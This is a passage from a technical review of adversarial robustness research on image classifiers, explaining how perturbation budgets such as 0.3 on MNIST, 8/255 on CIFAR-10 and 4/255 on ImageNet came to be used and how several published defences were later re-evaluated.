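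They also found that the rounding network and the Mądry network failed under the same attacks. When they rotated each digit by 20 degrees and then ran the iterative attack, both networks fell to 65% accuracy, although their error on the rotated digits without the attack was below 5%. When they also flipped five random pixels per image, both fell below 50%. Evidently, the protection each network had learned or inherited was specific to small changes in brightness.

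### Rounding also hides the gradient

Like thermometer encoding, rounding has no useful gradient, so the 11.4% error could be far too low.

No attack at 0.3 can flip more than about 6% of the rounded pixels in an average image, whether or not it uses gradients. But a network might still misclassify a digit after 47 well-chosen flips.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested a rounding network more thoroughly. They replaced the missing gradient with an approximation, estimated gradients numerically from the network's outputs, and tried adversarial images made for other networks. No single attack at 0.3 brought accuracy below 67%, but taking the best attack for each image lowered it to 64%. By the same measure, the Mądry network's accuracy was 88%, and an ordinary network without rounding scored 0%.

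Rounding does give some protection, but less than the first test suggested. Since it still takes the model from 0% to 64% without any adversarial training, 0.3 on MNIST is a poor test of whether a training method works.

### Thresholds inside the trained network

Mądry and colleagues looked inside their own MNIST network and found that it had learned something close to rounding. Its first layer has 32 filters, which normally combine neighbouring pixels into features such as edges. After adversarial training only three were in use, and each had a single non-zero weight. A filter with one weight just rescales the image. Together with the next operation, it computes

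ReLU(αx − β), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

The output stays at 0 until the pixel is bright enough for αx to exceed β. With α = 1, the attacker can't lift any pixel darker than β − ε over the threshold. The first layer therefore passed on three copies of the image, each thresholded at a different brightness, and the second layer used only those three. The network also needed stronger evidence to predict some digits than others, perhaps because those digits are easier to attack. A second network, trained from a different random start, developed the same features.

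The group then tried to build these features in by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image. There are two plausible explanations for why this failed when rounding succeeded. One is that a threshold of this kind protects only dark pixels. With ReLU(x − 0.3), a black pixel raised to 0.3 still gives 0, but lowering a white pixel from 1 to 0.7 cuts the output from 0.7 to 0.4, so the attacker can still fade the strokes. Rounding gives 1 for both values. The other is that the threshold gives PGD a usable gradient on bright pixels, while rounding doesn't.

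Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), including three members of the Mądry group, tested thresholds more systematically in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed channels, ReLU(x − t), which ignores small changes to black pixels, and ReLU(1 − x − t), which ignores small changes to white ones. With t = 0.1 and ordinary training, the network was nearly as robust as the best published ones at a budget of 0.1. That is a third of the usual budget, so this result doesn't contradict the failure of the hand-built networks at 0.3. With adversarial training, the thresholds greatly reduced the number of training images needed to reach a given robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, thresholds made no significant difference.

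Schmidt and colleagues had predicted this from a mathematical model of black-and-white images. Each of two classes has a pattern of d pixels with values −1 or +1, one pattern being the negative of the other. An image copies the pattern of its class, but each pixel is correct with a probability only somewhat above one half. In the setting they studied:

- One training image is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error on clean images.
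- A linear classifier that must also withstand L-infinity attacks needs many more images, and the number grows with d.
- If the classifier first replaces each pixel by its sign, one image is enough again, for any budget below 1.

The sign step works because it restores the original image exactly. A budget of 1 on a scale from −1 to +1 is half the range, which is also the point at which an attacker can turn the image into the grey square.

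They contrasted this with a model in which pixel values vary continuously, following a bell curve around the class pattern. In that model, every learning method needs a number of images that grows roughly with the square root of d. Real photographs are more complicated than either model, but their pixels are much closer to the continuous one. The training results fit this account. On MNIST, robust accuracy was about 90% on test images and only slightly higher on training images. On CIFAR-10, it was nearly 100% on training images but only 47% on test images.

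### The same network under other norms

Thresholds stop an attacker who must make small changes everywhere. They offer little against one who may make large changes to a few pixels, as the L2 norm allows. Schott and colleagues tested this case, along with the L0 "norm", which simply counts the altered pixels. They also built a new classifier, analysis by synthesis (ABS), which trains a separate generative model for each digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. Binary ABS is the same classifier with rounded inputs. These are the accuracies left after the best attack on each image:

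| Classifier | Clean | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Network with rounded inputs | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Mądry network | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The Mądry network did worse than an undefended network when the attacker could change twelve pixels. Changing four or fewer pixels was enough to make it misclassify half of the test images, compared with nine or fewer for the undefended network.

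Mądry and colleagues reported good accuracy at L2 budgets as large as 4.5, but they tested with PGD. Schott and colleagues used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted class, and found adversarial examples at a median L2 distance of 1.4, where the PGD results had implied more than 5. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced the discrepancy to the threshold filters. Most MNIST pixels are 0, where a threshold filter is flat. An L2 attacker can change the output by pushing such a pixel past the threshold, but PGD relies on the gradient, which is zero there.

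Testing at 0.3 also favored the Mądry network, which had trained at exactly that value. Schott and colleagues measured the smallest successful L-infinity change for each image. The median was 0.34 for both the Mądry network and the network with rounded inputs, and 0.44 for Binary ABS. By that measure, adversarial training was no better than rounding, and a test at 0.35 would have put Binary ABS well ahead.

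The ABS figures call for some caution, because the classifier runs an optimisation for every image and has no readily available gradient. Schott and colleagues designed an attack for it but acknowledged that stronger ones might exist. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that their evaluation used no random restarts, so the published accuracies are upper bounds.

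### MNIST since 2019

Schott and colleagues concluded that MNIST was far from solved. Tramèr and Boneh agreed that it was too early to abandon the dataset, but accepted that its L-infinity test was easy. They could train separate networks to resist L-infinity, L1 or L2 attacks at budgets of 0.3, 10 and 2 respectively. When they trained one network against all three, it again learned thresholds, which hid the gradients that the L1 and L2 training attacks relied on. Its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that need no gradient. MNIST was therefore still a demanding test of robustness in several norms at once.

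Most comparisons of defences used a single norm, however, and for these researchers moved to photographs. Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but not for MNIST, and didn't explain the omission. One entry rule excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero, and they give rounding the input as an example, so the simplest MNIST defence would have been ineligible anyway. They also warned that researchers had tested new attacks on the same few public MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks so often that some attacks might work unusually well only on those networks.

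MNIST has stayed in use longer in verification, where researchers try to prove that no permitted change alters a prediction. The computation needed for exact proofs grows very quickly with network size, so small images are a practical advantage, as they are for teaching. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, used networks whose weights and internal signals take only two values, except that some weights are set to zero. They expressed each robustness question as a logic problem, and a solver either found an adversarial example or proved that none exists. Their networks also round the input, in steps of 2ε when trained for a budget of ε. Rounding can hide gradients, but this doesn't affect the solver's results because it doesn't use them. The method gave exact results on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, hundreds to thousands of times faster than an exact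 verifier for conventional networks of the same design.

MNIST was still in use for this purpose in October 2025. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) tests its methods on nine MNIST networks and ten images, one for each digit, mostly using the L1 norm. For each network and image, it uses binary search to find the largest ε that the verifier can prove safe within a time limit, so there is no fixed budget.

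## Why is the budget 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10?

Early work on ImageNet let an attacker change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, twice the CIFAR-10 budget. A prominent defence at 16/255 then failed, and ImageNet networks proved very hard to protect against an attacker who accepts any wrong answer. By 2019 researchers were reporting results at 2 and 4 levels, and 4/255 became the convention. The researchers who established 4/255 did not derive it, and probably chose it because they could train networks to withstand it.

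### Sixteen levels as faint noise

The limit of 16 goes back to *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested whether adversarial examples still work after being printed and photographed. They first attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network, without printing the images, using all 50,000 validation images and budgets from 2 to 128 levels. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to a budget of 32 and fell almost to zero at 128, by which point people couldn't recognise the pictures either. Iterative attacks, which moved each value one level at a time, reduced accuracy more with finer changes.

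For the rest of the work they kept ε at or below 16, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all, and because attacks of that size often fool the network. The first reason is a judgement by eye. The second depends on how weak the network was, and it would also have justified a much smaller cap, since the network was already failing at ε = 2.

Google Brain used the same ceiling for a public contest at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Teams submitted programs that attacked or defended ImageNet-style classifiers, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 new images. For each batch of 100 images, they drew the budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels and told the attacking program which one applied. So 4/255 was already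 in use on ImageNet in 2017, as the smallest of the four budgets.

The final scores combined results from all four budgets, and the attackers could neither inspect nor query the defences. The winning defence, a network trained to remove adversarial noise, classified about 95% of the altered images correctly overall, but only 11.8% of those produced by the attack most damaging to it. Of the 107 defences, the one in 24th place had the highest worst-case accuracy, at 53.6%.

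The winner's average mostly reflected how weak the attacks were. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that a later attack by Uesato and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the winner's defence and two others to below 1% on ImageNet. That attack used a budget of 2 levels, half the smallest in the competition.

### Adversarial logit pairing at 16/255

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) was the first paper to apply adversarial training with PGD to ImageNet. Training took about six days on 53 GPUs. The largest ImageNet budget was again 16 levels, compared with 12 for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

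Adversarial training on its own did little at this size. Under white-box attack the network classified 3.9% of images correctly, against 0.7% for an ordinary network. Kannan and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training loss. A network's logits are the raw class scores it computes before turning them into probabilities. The new term penalises any difference between the logits for a clean image and those for its attacked version:

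total loss = adversarial training loss + λ · average over images of D( f(x), f(x + δ) ),

where f(x) is the list of logits, D measures the distance between two such lists, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With this addition, they reported an accuracy of 27.9%.

About four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) refuted the claim in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released, using the same budget of 16/255. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released test code from 20 to 100 alone reduced accuracy significantly. Their own version of PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network give the wrong label the attacker had chosen for 98.6% of images. When the attack accepted any wrong label, accuracy was 0.1%.

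Their plots suggest that the first test missed this because logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface around an image bumpier, so gradient steps took longer to reach an adversarial example. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from different networks, which they had not released. Engstrom and colleagues therefore refuted the robustness claim only for the released network, because outsiders could not test the networks that produced the 27.9% figure.

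### One chosen class or any wrong class

Kannan and colleagues trained and tested only against targeted attacks, in which the attacker must make the network predict one particular wrong class. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class counts. Many of ImageNet's thousand classes are similar, and in 2016 Kurakin and colleagues called it uninteresting when a network mistakes one breed of sled dog for another. Athalye and colleagues also recommended targeted attacks for ImageNet in their 2018 re-evaluation of defences.

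As Engstrom and colleagues pointed out, this advice suits someone demonstrating an attack. Forcing a model to predict a chosen class is harder than causing any error, so success is stronger evidence. For a defence, resisting only these targeted attacks is weaker evidence, because they are harder to carry out.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) show the size of the gap in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, where they tested networks of the same design, ResNet-152, both ways. The denoising network in the table has extra layers meant to clean up its internal signals. Local linearisation is the training method Qin and colleagues proposed.

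| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Targeted attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Denoising network | 4/255 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| Local linearisation | 4/255 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| Denoising network | 16/255 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| Local linearisation | 16/255 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

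At 4/255 an attacker can almost never force the model to predict a randomly chosen class, but can still push accuracy well below 50%. At 16/255 a targeted attack fails against the defence on most images, but an untargeted attack leaves only about 6 or 7 in 100 correctly classified. Qin and colleagues used only 1,000 test images, so the three untargeted figures at 16/255 are too close to rank.

Other researchers had reached the same view of large budgets. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) studied universal perturbations, where the attacker must add the same pattern to every image. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet to keep 42.0% accuracy against such a pattern at 10 levels, with a clean accuracy of 49.5%. But in the version published in 2020, they wrote that no ImageNet model could resist untargeted attacks of that size when the attacker tailors the change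 to each image. They added that an ordinary ImageNet network often fails at 2 levels, and that defences against tailored attacks therefore concentrated on small budgets.

Training at 16/255 also made networks much worse on ordinary pictures. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, measured the cost for three sizes of network:

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, trained at 16/255 |
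|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 51.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.1% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.6% | 57.3% |

The loss of clean accuracy depends on the training recipe. Qin and colleagues tested another team's ResNet-152 at 16/255, and its clean accuracy was 64.1%, about 7 points above the figure here. Even so, a model trained at 16/255 in 2019 lost more than a tenth of its correct answers on clean images and still had almost no protection against an untargeted attack.

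### The first results at 2/255 and 4/255

Attacks used small budgets before anyone built a lasting defence against them. Kurakin and colleagues began their 2016 sweep at 2/255, the competition included 4/255, and Uesato and colleagues attacked at 2/255. In April 2019 Shafahi and colleagues reported training an ImageNet network against untargeted attacks with budgets from 2/255 to 7/255, which they believed was the first success of its kind.

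The main aim of "free" adversarial training was to reduce the computation that training needs. Ordinary adversarial training computes several gradients to build each attack and then another to update the network. "Free" training uses one gradient computation to update both the network and the perturbation, and repeats each batch of images several times so that the perturbation has time to develop. Training a ResNet-50 this way took about two days on four graphics processors. The network kept 43.4% accuracy at 2/255, where an ordinary network kept about 0.05%. At 4/255, a network trained in the same way kept 31.8%.

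They also wrote that researchers typically use a smaller ε for untargeted attacks because these are harder to defend against, and observed that robust networks become difficult to train when ε is large. They didn't justify the small values by whether people can see the perturbations.

Later teams kept the two values so they could compare results. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained with single FGSM steps from a random starting point, which took 12 hours instead of 52. They compared the results with those of free training at 2/255 and 4/255. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) also gave results for both budgets, but under AutoAttack. The table gives ResNet-50 accuracies from both papers, with clean accuracy in brackets.

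| Training method | Test | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | PGD, 2020 | 43.3% (64.4%) | 31.1% (60.4%) |
| FGSM from a random start | PGD, 2020 | 43.4% (60.9%) | 30.2% (55.5%) |
| Free | AutoAttack, 2022 | 40.8% (65.8%) | 22.4% (64.3%) |
| FGSM from a random start | AutoAttack, 2022 | 43.6% (67.8%) | 0.0% (66.8%) |

The last row is a case of catastrophic overfitting. In 2022 the FGSM-trained network looked like the better of the two at 2/255 but had no robustness at 4/255. Wong and colleagues had avoided this collapse at 4/255 with their own settings, so the method can work at the larger budget. Still, the fragility is visible at 4/255 and not at 2/255. This is one practical argument for preferring 4/255, though nobody gave it when the value was spreading.

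Qin and colleagues used 4/255 as their main ImageNet budget in July 2019. Their method penalises the gap between the true loss at an altered image and the loss that the gradient at the original image predicts:

| L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x) |.

If this gap is small for every perturbation within the budget, the loss is nearly linear there, and a two-step attack finds a perturbation almost as damaging as a thirty-step attack does. Training took 7 hours on 128 TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training, and raised accuracy at 4/255 from 39.7% to 47.0%.

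### Was 4/255 a matter of what networks could manage?

The timing supports this explanation, since researchers moved to small budgets after the failure at 16/255. "Adversarial Training for Free!" also gives the difficulty of untargeted attacks as the reason for the move. The smaller budgets were easy to accept because an undefended ImageNet network has almost no accuracy left at 2/255, so a result at 2/255 or 4/255 could still count as an improvement.

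The halved budget also makes ImageNet about as hard as CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues' best networks reached 52.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 47.0% on ImageNet at 4/255. The true gap is probably somewhat wider, because they used a less thorough attack on ImageNet, where trying all 1,000 classes in turn would have taken days on 50 graphics processors. Still, both accuracies leave room for one method to clearly beat another, whereas at 16/255 on ImageNet every method scored below 8%.

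Qin and colleagues themselves raised a different objection to 16/255. They found that the changes to the images were no longer imperceptible, because parts of objects from other classes seemed to lie over the original image. They suspected that the budget was too large and called for a debate on what robustness on ImageNet should mean.

This seems to contradict the 2016 judgement that 16 levels look like faint noise. Both observations can be right, because a perturbation's appearance depends on the network under attack as well as on ε. A scattered pattern is enough to fool an ordinary network, but fooling an adversarially trained one requires a perturbation that resembles another class. Shafahi and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 30 levels, attacks on adversarially trained networks produced images that looked like the class the network wrongly predicted. A budget whose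 perturbations seemed invisible in 2016 could therefore produce visible ones once defences improved.

The appearance of perturbed images gave researchers a reason to abandon 16/255, but it doesn't explain why they settled on 4/255. Qin and colleagues tested nothing between 4 and 16, and the competition had also treated 8 and 12 as acceptable. On CIFAR-10, researchers had been able to train models to resist perturbations of 8/255 since 2017, and had no reason to lower the budget. The two budgets differ mostly because ImageNet was harder to defend than CIFAR-10 when each budget became established.

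### What more pixels give the attacker

ImageNet images are also much larger than CIFAR-10 images, and researchers disagree about how image size affects what budget is fair. Croce and colleagues apply 4/255 to every ImageNet network on RobustBench, regardless of input size, because the L-infinity norm limits the change to each pixel value separately.

Enlarging an image by copying pixels doesn't change the L∞ size of a perturbation. If each pixel of a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image becomes a 7 by 7 block in a 224 by 224 image, a change of 8 levels is still a change of 8 levels, while the L2 distance grows sevenfold. Shrinking an image by averaging blocks can't increase the largest change either.

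But the same limit per value can allow a stronger attack on the enlarged picture. The attacker can still make every change that was possible in the small picture, and can also change the 49 pixels of each block independently. This extra freedom helps the attacker if the network's output depends on detail inside the blocks.

The gain is largest in the linear argument that Goodfellow and colleagues made in 2014, where small changes to many inputs add up. If the weights have average size m, a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can shift the output by about 96m. On a 224-by-224 colour image, a budget of 4/255 can shift it by about 2,361m, more than 24 times as much despite the halved budget. To bring the shift back to 96m, the ImageNet budget would have to be about a sixth of one pixel level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

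That calculation assumes that the weights stay the same size as the picture grows, but they can shrink. Suppose a network averages each 7-by-7 block of pixels and then treats the result as a CIFAR-10 image. There are 49 times as many pixels, but each has a forty-ninth of the weight, so the largest shift at 8/255 is still 96m. Real networks presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, depending on how much fine detail they use. The linear argument shows that resolution can matter a great deal, but it doesn't support halving the budget in particular.

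*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence on detail, although its subject was transfer learning. Salman and colleagues trained ImageNet networks at a range of L2 budgets and reused them to classify twelve other datasets. The training budget that worked best was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100. For most of the other datasets it was about ten times smaller.

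Salman and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how fine the distinctions between classes were. For example, if a single pixel determines the class, and it is 0 for one class and δ for the other, a network trained to ignore every change up to ε can't tell the classes apart when δ is smaller than ε. To test the idea, they shrank the pictures in all the datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, which removed fine detail. The curves of accuracy against training budget then looked almost the same as those for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

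This is the best available argument for using a smaller budget on detailed photographs than on thumbnails. A network that must tell dog breeds apart may need the differences that training with a large budget teaches it to ignore. But the experiment used L2 budgets and measured accuracy on clean images. Salman and colleagues also called resolution a crude proxy and their evidence inconclusive. The experiment appeared a year after the first 4/255 results, so it can't have been the original reason for choosing that budget.

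### If a detector can spot the attack

Another objection, made by Lorenz and colleagues (2021) in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a Suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, is that the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong. They found that even simple detectors can pick out images that AutoAttack has altered at that budget, and that detection is easier still at higher resolutions. On this view, an attacker who wanted to escape notice would have to make smaller changes, and the benchmark tests networks against attacks that a simple detector would stop.

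The weak point is that AutoAttack is designed only to cause a wrong answer, without regard to detection. An attacker who knows about a detector can look for a change that fools both the detector and the classifier, and Kurakin and colleagues warned in their account of the competition that detectors tend to fail against such attackers. One example is the detection-based defence that Athalye and colleagues broke at 0.031.

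An attacker who must also avoid a detector may need more of the budget to succeed. The detection rates of Lorenz and colleagues show how easy one standard attack is to detect at 8/255. Showing that the budget itself is too large would require running attacks designed to evade the detector at several values of ε and finding that they fail at realistic values.

### The distance between classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports that the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart, almost seven times 8/255. The sets of images within 8/255 of each training image therefore don't overlap between classes.

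A classifier could therefore, in principle, be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at 8/255 on those images, so the labels of the training images don't explain why real networks fall short. But the measurement gives only an upper limit on the budget, and it doesn't show how the pictures between two training images look to a person.

Balaji and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about 8 levels on CIFAR-10. They wrote that the sets around images of different classes do overlap, and showed a picture of a bird changed into something like a deer within the budget. The two claims concern different pictures, because the deer in their example isn't in the training set. Whether it really is a deer depends on a viewer's judgement and can't be determined from a table of distances.

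Their remedy was to give each training image its own budget. After a warm-up with one shared value, the algorithm tries a slightly larger budget for each image, keeps it if PGD fails to fool the network, and otherwise returns to the old value or a smaller one. Images that ended up with small budgets often looked ambiguous and changed their apparent class when perturbed by 16 levels, while those with large budgets kept a clear class. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using individual budgets raised clean accuracy from 83.2% to 87.3%, while accuracy under a strong attack at 8/255 fell from 42.4% to 41.2%.

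On ImageNet they compared the method with training at a fixed 16/255, using targeted attacks. The method raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 51.0% to 62.7% and its accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 50.9% to 61.5%, but lowered its accuracy at 16/255 from 35.8% to 22.7%. A fixed budget of 16/255 was evidently too large for many of the images. The algorithm sets each image's budget by what the network can withstand, so these budgets don't show the right value for each image. An image may receive a small budget because its class is unclear, or because the network has not yet learned to recognise it.

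The distance between classes also doesn't readily explain why the ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 one. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so there are more places where two pictures can differ by a large amount, which tends to increase the L-infinity distance between them. ImageNet also has more images and more closely related classes, which tend to reduce the distance between classes, but nothing suggests that these effects should combine to give exactly one half.

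## How were the L2, L1 and certified budgets set?

Most of these budgets are round numbers that researchers adopted without converting them from 8/255 or 4/255, usually without giving a reason. The main exception is 36/255, an L2 budget for certified defences, which researchers derived from an L-infinity budget, apparently with an arithmetic error. Certified defences tend to use smaller budgets than other defences because proofs get much harder as the budget grows.

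### Converting a budget between norms

If an attacker moves all d values of an image by the full L-infinity budget ε, the L2 length of the change is

√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d.

For 8/255 on CIFAR-10 this comes to 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker limited to 0.5 therefore can't make the largest changes that 8/255 allows, but can make others that 8/255 forbids. Any one of these uses up an L2 budget of 0.5:

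- one value changed by 127 levels
- 63 values changed by 16 levels each
- 254 values changed by 8 levels each
- all 3,072 values changed by about 2.3 levels each

Neither budget contains the other, so robustness at one guarantees little at the other. A network that withstands every L-infinity change up to 8/255 is certain to withstand L2 changes only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Robustness to every L2 change up to 0.5 guarantees robustness to L-infinity changes only up to 2.3/255.

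One way to match the budgets is to set the L2 budget to ε√d, where d is the number of input values. This is the largest L2 norm of any change allowed by an L-infinity budget of ε. The L2 attacker can then make every change the L-infinity attacker can, and many others. On CIFAR-10, an ε of 8/255 gives an L2 budget of 1.74, which is enough to move three values from zero to full brightness.

Another way is to give both attackers equally large sets of permitted changes. The L-infinity changes fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of 2ε, and the L2 changes fill a ball. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) gives the radius of the ball with the same volume as the cube:

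r = ε · (2/√π) · Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For images of ordinary size, r is about 0.48 · ε√d, roughly half the length of the longest change. The table applies both methods to the usual L-infinity budgets.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | L2 budget by longest change | L2 budget by equal volume | Usual L2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 2 |
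| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224, 4/255 | 6.09 | 2.95 | 2 or 3 |

Only the ImageNet value of 3 is close to either conversion, and that may be a coincidence. Converted the other way, an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 has the same volume as an L-infinity budget of about 4.7 levels.

An L2 ball with the same volume as the L∞ cube hardly overlaps it. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) bounds the share of the cube that lies inside the equal-volume ball at 10⁻¹⁴⁴ for MNIST and 10⁻⁵⁷⁸ for CIFAR-10. A random point in the cube has an L2 length of about ε√(d/3), which is 1.00 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With thousands of dimensions, almost every point has nearly this length and so lies outside the ball, whose radius is 0.84.

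Attackers don't choose changes at random, so those tiny shares don't show how often an attack in one norm also stays within the other norm's budget. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) checked this with PGD. None of the adversarial examples found under an L1 budget lay within the L-infinity budget, even though most of the L1 set's volume lies inside the L-infinity set, and none found under the L-infinity budget lay within the L1 budget. On MNIST, the examples found under the L2 budget did lie within the L-infinity budget. A proof of L-infinity robustness still gave no useful L2 guarantee there, because an L2 guarantee has to cover every change within the L2 budget, not only the ones PGD finds.

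Accuracy measured at an L-infinity budget can't be converted into accuracy at an L2 budget either. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained two versions of the ConvNeXt-T network against L-infinity attacks at 4/255, changing only the layers that first process the image. The two versions had almost the same robust accuracy at 4/255, 48.6% and 49.5%, but at an L2 budget of 2 they had 38.0% and 48.4%.

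### The L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10

It is unclear who first used an L2 budget of 0.5, and early users don't seem to have explained it. The value was already common in 2019. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, published that year, included settings with ε = 0.50 and reported certified results at L2 distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and so on. Croce and colleagues then adopted 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 on RobustBench, referring only to thresholds established in the literature. Some papers write the budget as 128/255, which is about 0.502.

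The value 0.5 was most likely chosen because it is a round number in a plausible range. It meets the condition that the true class must not change, but so would 0.4 or 0.7. A budget of 0.5 allows a shift of 2.3 levels everywhere, which is practically invisible, or a shift of 127 levels in one colour of one pixel, which doesn't change what the image shows.

An L2 budget of 0.5 is a fairly mild test. The L-infinity-trained network that Croce and Hein fine-tuned did better at that budget than at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, although it had been trained only for the L-infinity test.

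### The unsettled budgets: ImageNet and the L1 norm

On ImageNet, Croce and Hein lowered their L2 budget from 3 to 2 and kept it at 2 in their 2023 work with Singh. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over the image, a budget of 3 allows a change of 2.0 levels per value, and a budget of 2 allows 1.3.

The L1 budgets differ more. Croce and Hein's ImageNet budget of 255 lets an attacker move 255 of an image's 150,528 values across the full range. Singh and colleagues used 75. They never trained against L1 attacks, and the small networks in their main comparison kept between 4% and 29% accuracy at that budget. At 255, the accuracies would presumably have been too low to show much difference between the networks, though they don't give this as their reason for choosing 75.

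CIFAR-10 had no common L1 budget in 2019. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) tested an adversarially trained network at L1 budgets including 5 and 8.75. The later convention of 12 probably comes from research on training one network against several norms. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* uses 12 only for two networks trained to resist L1 changes, one of them from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. It uses 2 and 4 for ordinary networks.

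One L1 budget would not suit both kinds of network. At a budget of 4, an attack succeeded on 96% of the images that an ordinary ResNet-18 had classified correctly, but on only about 9% of those that the network trained to resist L1 changes had classified correctly. That budget is therefore too small to test the second network well, but with a budget of 12 the attack would succeed on almost every image for the first.

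An L1 budget also doesn't determine what the altered image looks like. The same 2026 experiments added a cap on the change to any single value. With a cap of 16 levels, the attack on the ordinary ResNet-18 still succeeded on 92.7% of images. On ImageNet, with an L1 budget of 20, a cap of 4 levels reduced the success rate against a ResNet-50 only from 89.0% to 85.0%. So L1 attacks can often satisfy a strict L-infinity limit too, when they are designed to. The PGD attacks of 2019 had no such limit, which helps explain why none of their L1 examples lay within the L-infinity budget.

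For networks trained against L-infinity attacks, however, every cap tested, even one of 64 levels, reduced the strongest attack's success by more than a twentieth. This makes sense because the training had removed many of the networks' weaknesses to small changes.

### Why certified defences use smaller budgets

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within the budget would cause an error. A crude proof method can fail on an image even when no change within the budget would fool the network.

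Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain one common method. It relies on the network's Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how strongly the network can amplify a change to its input. If the highest class score exceeds the second highest by a margin M, then no change with an L2 length up to

M / (√2 · L)

can alter the prediction. With L = 1, a margin of 0.2 is enough to certify a distance of 36/255, and a margin of 0.71 certifies 0.5.

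A small value for L is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid limit, but it assumes that every layer amplifies the change as much as it can. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give L = 1,024, even if no real image produces an amplification above 10. The proof then covers only about a hundredth of the true safe distance. Designers of certified networks avoid this by building every layer with a constant of 1.

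For L-infinity budgets, researchers often use interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the network. These bounds can overestimate how much a perturbation changes the output. Suppose two units both output the same pixel value x, which can vary by ε in either direction, and a third unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two inputs as independent and allows anything from −2ε to 2ε. Such errors build up from layer to layer and grow with ε.

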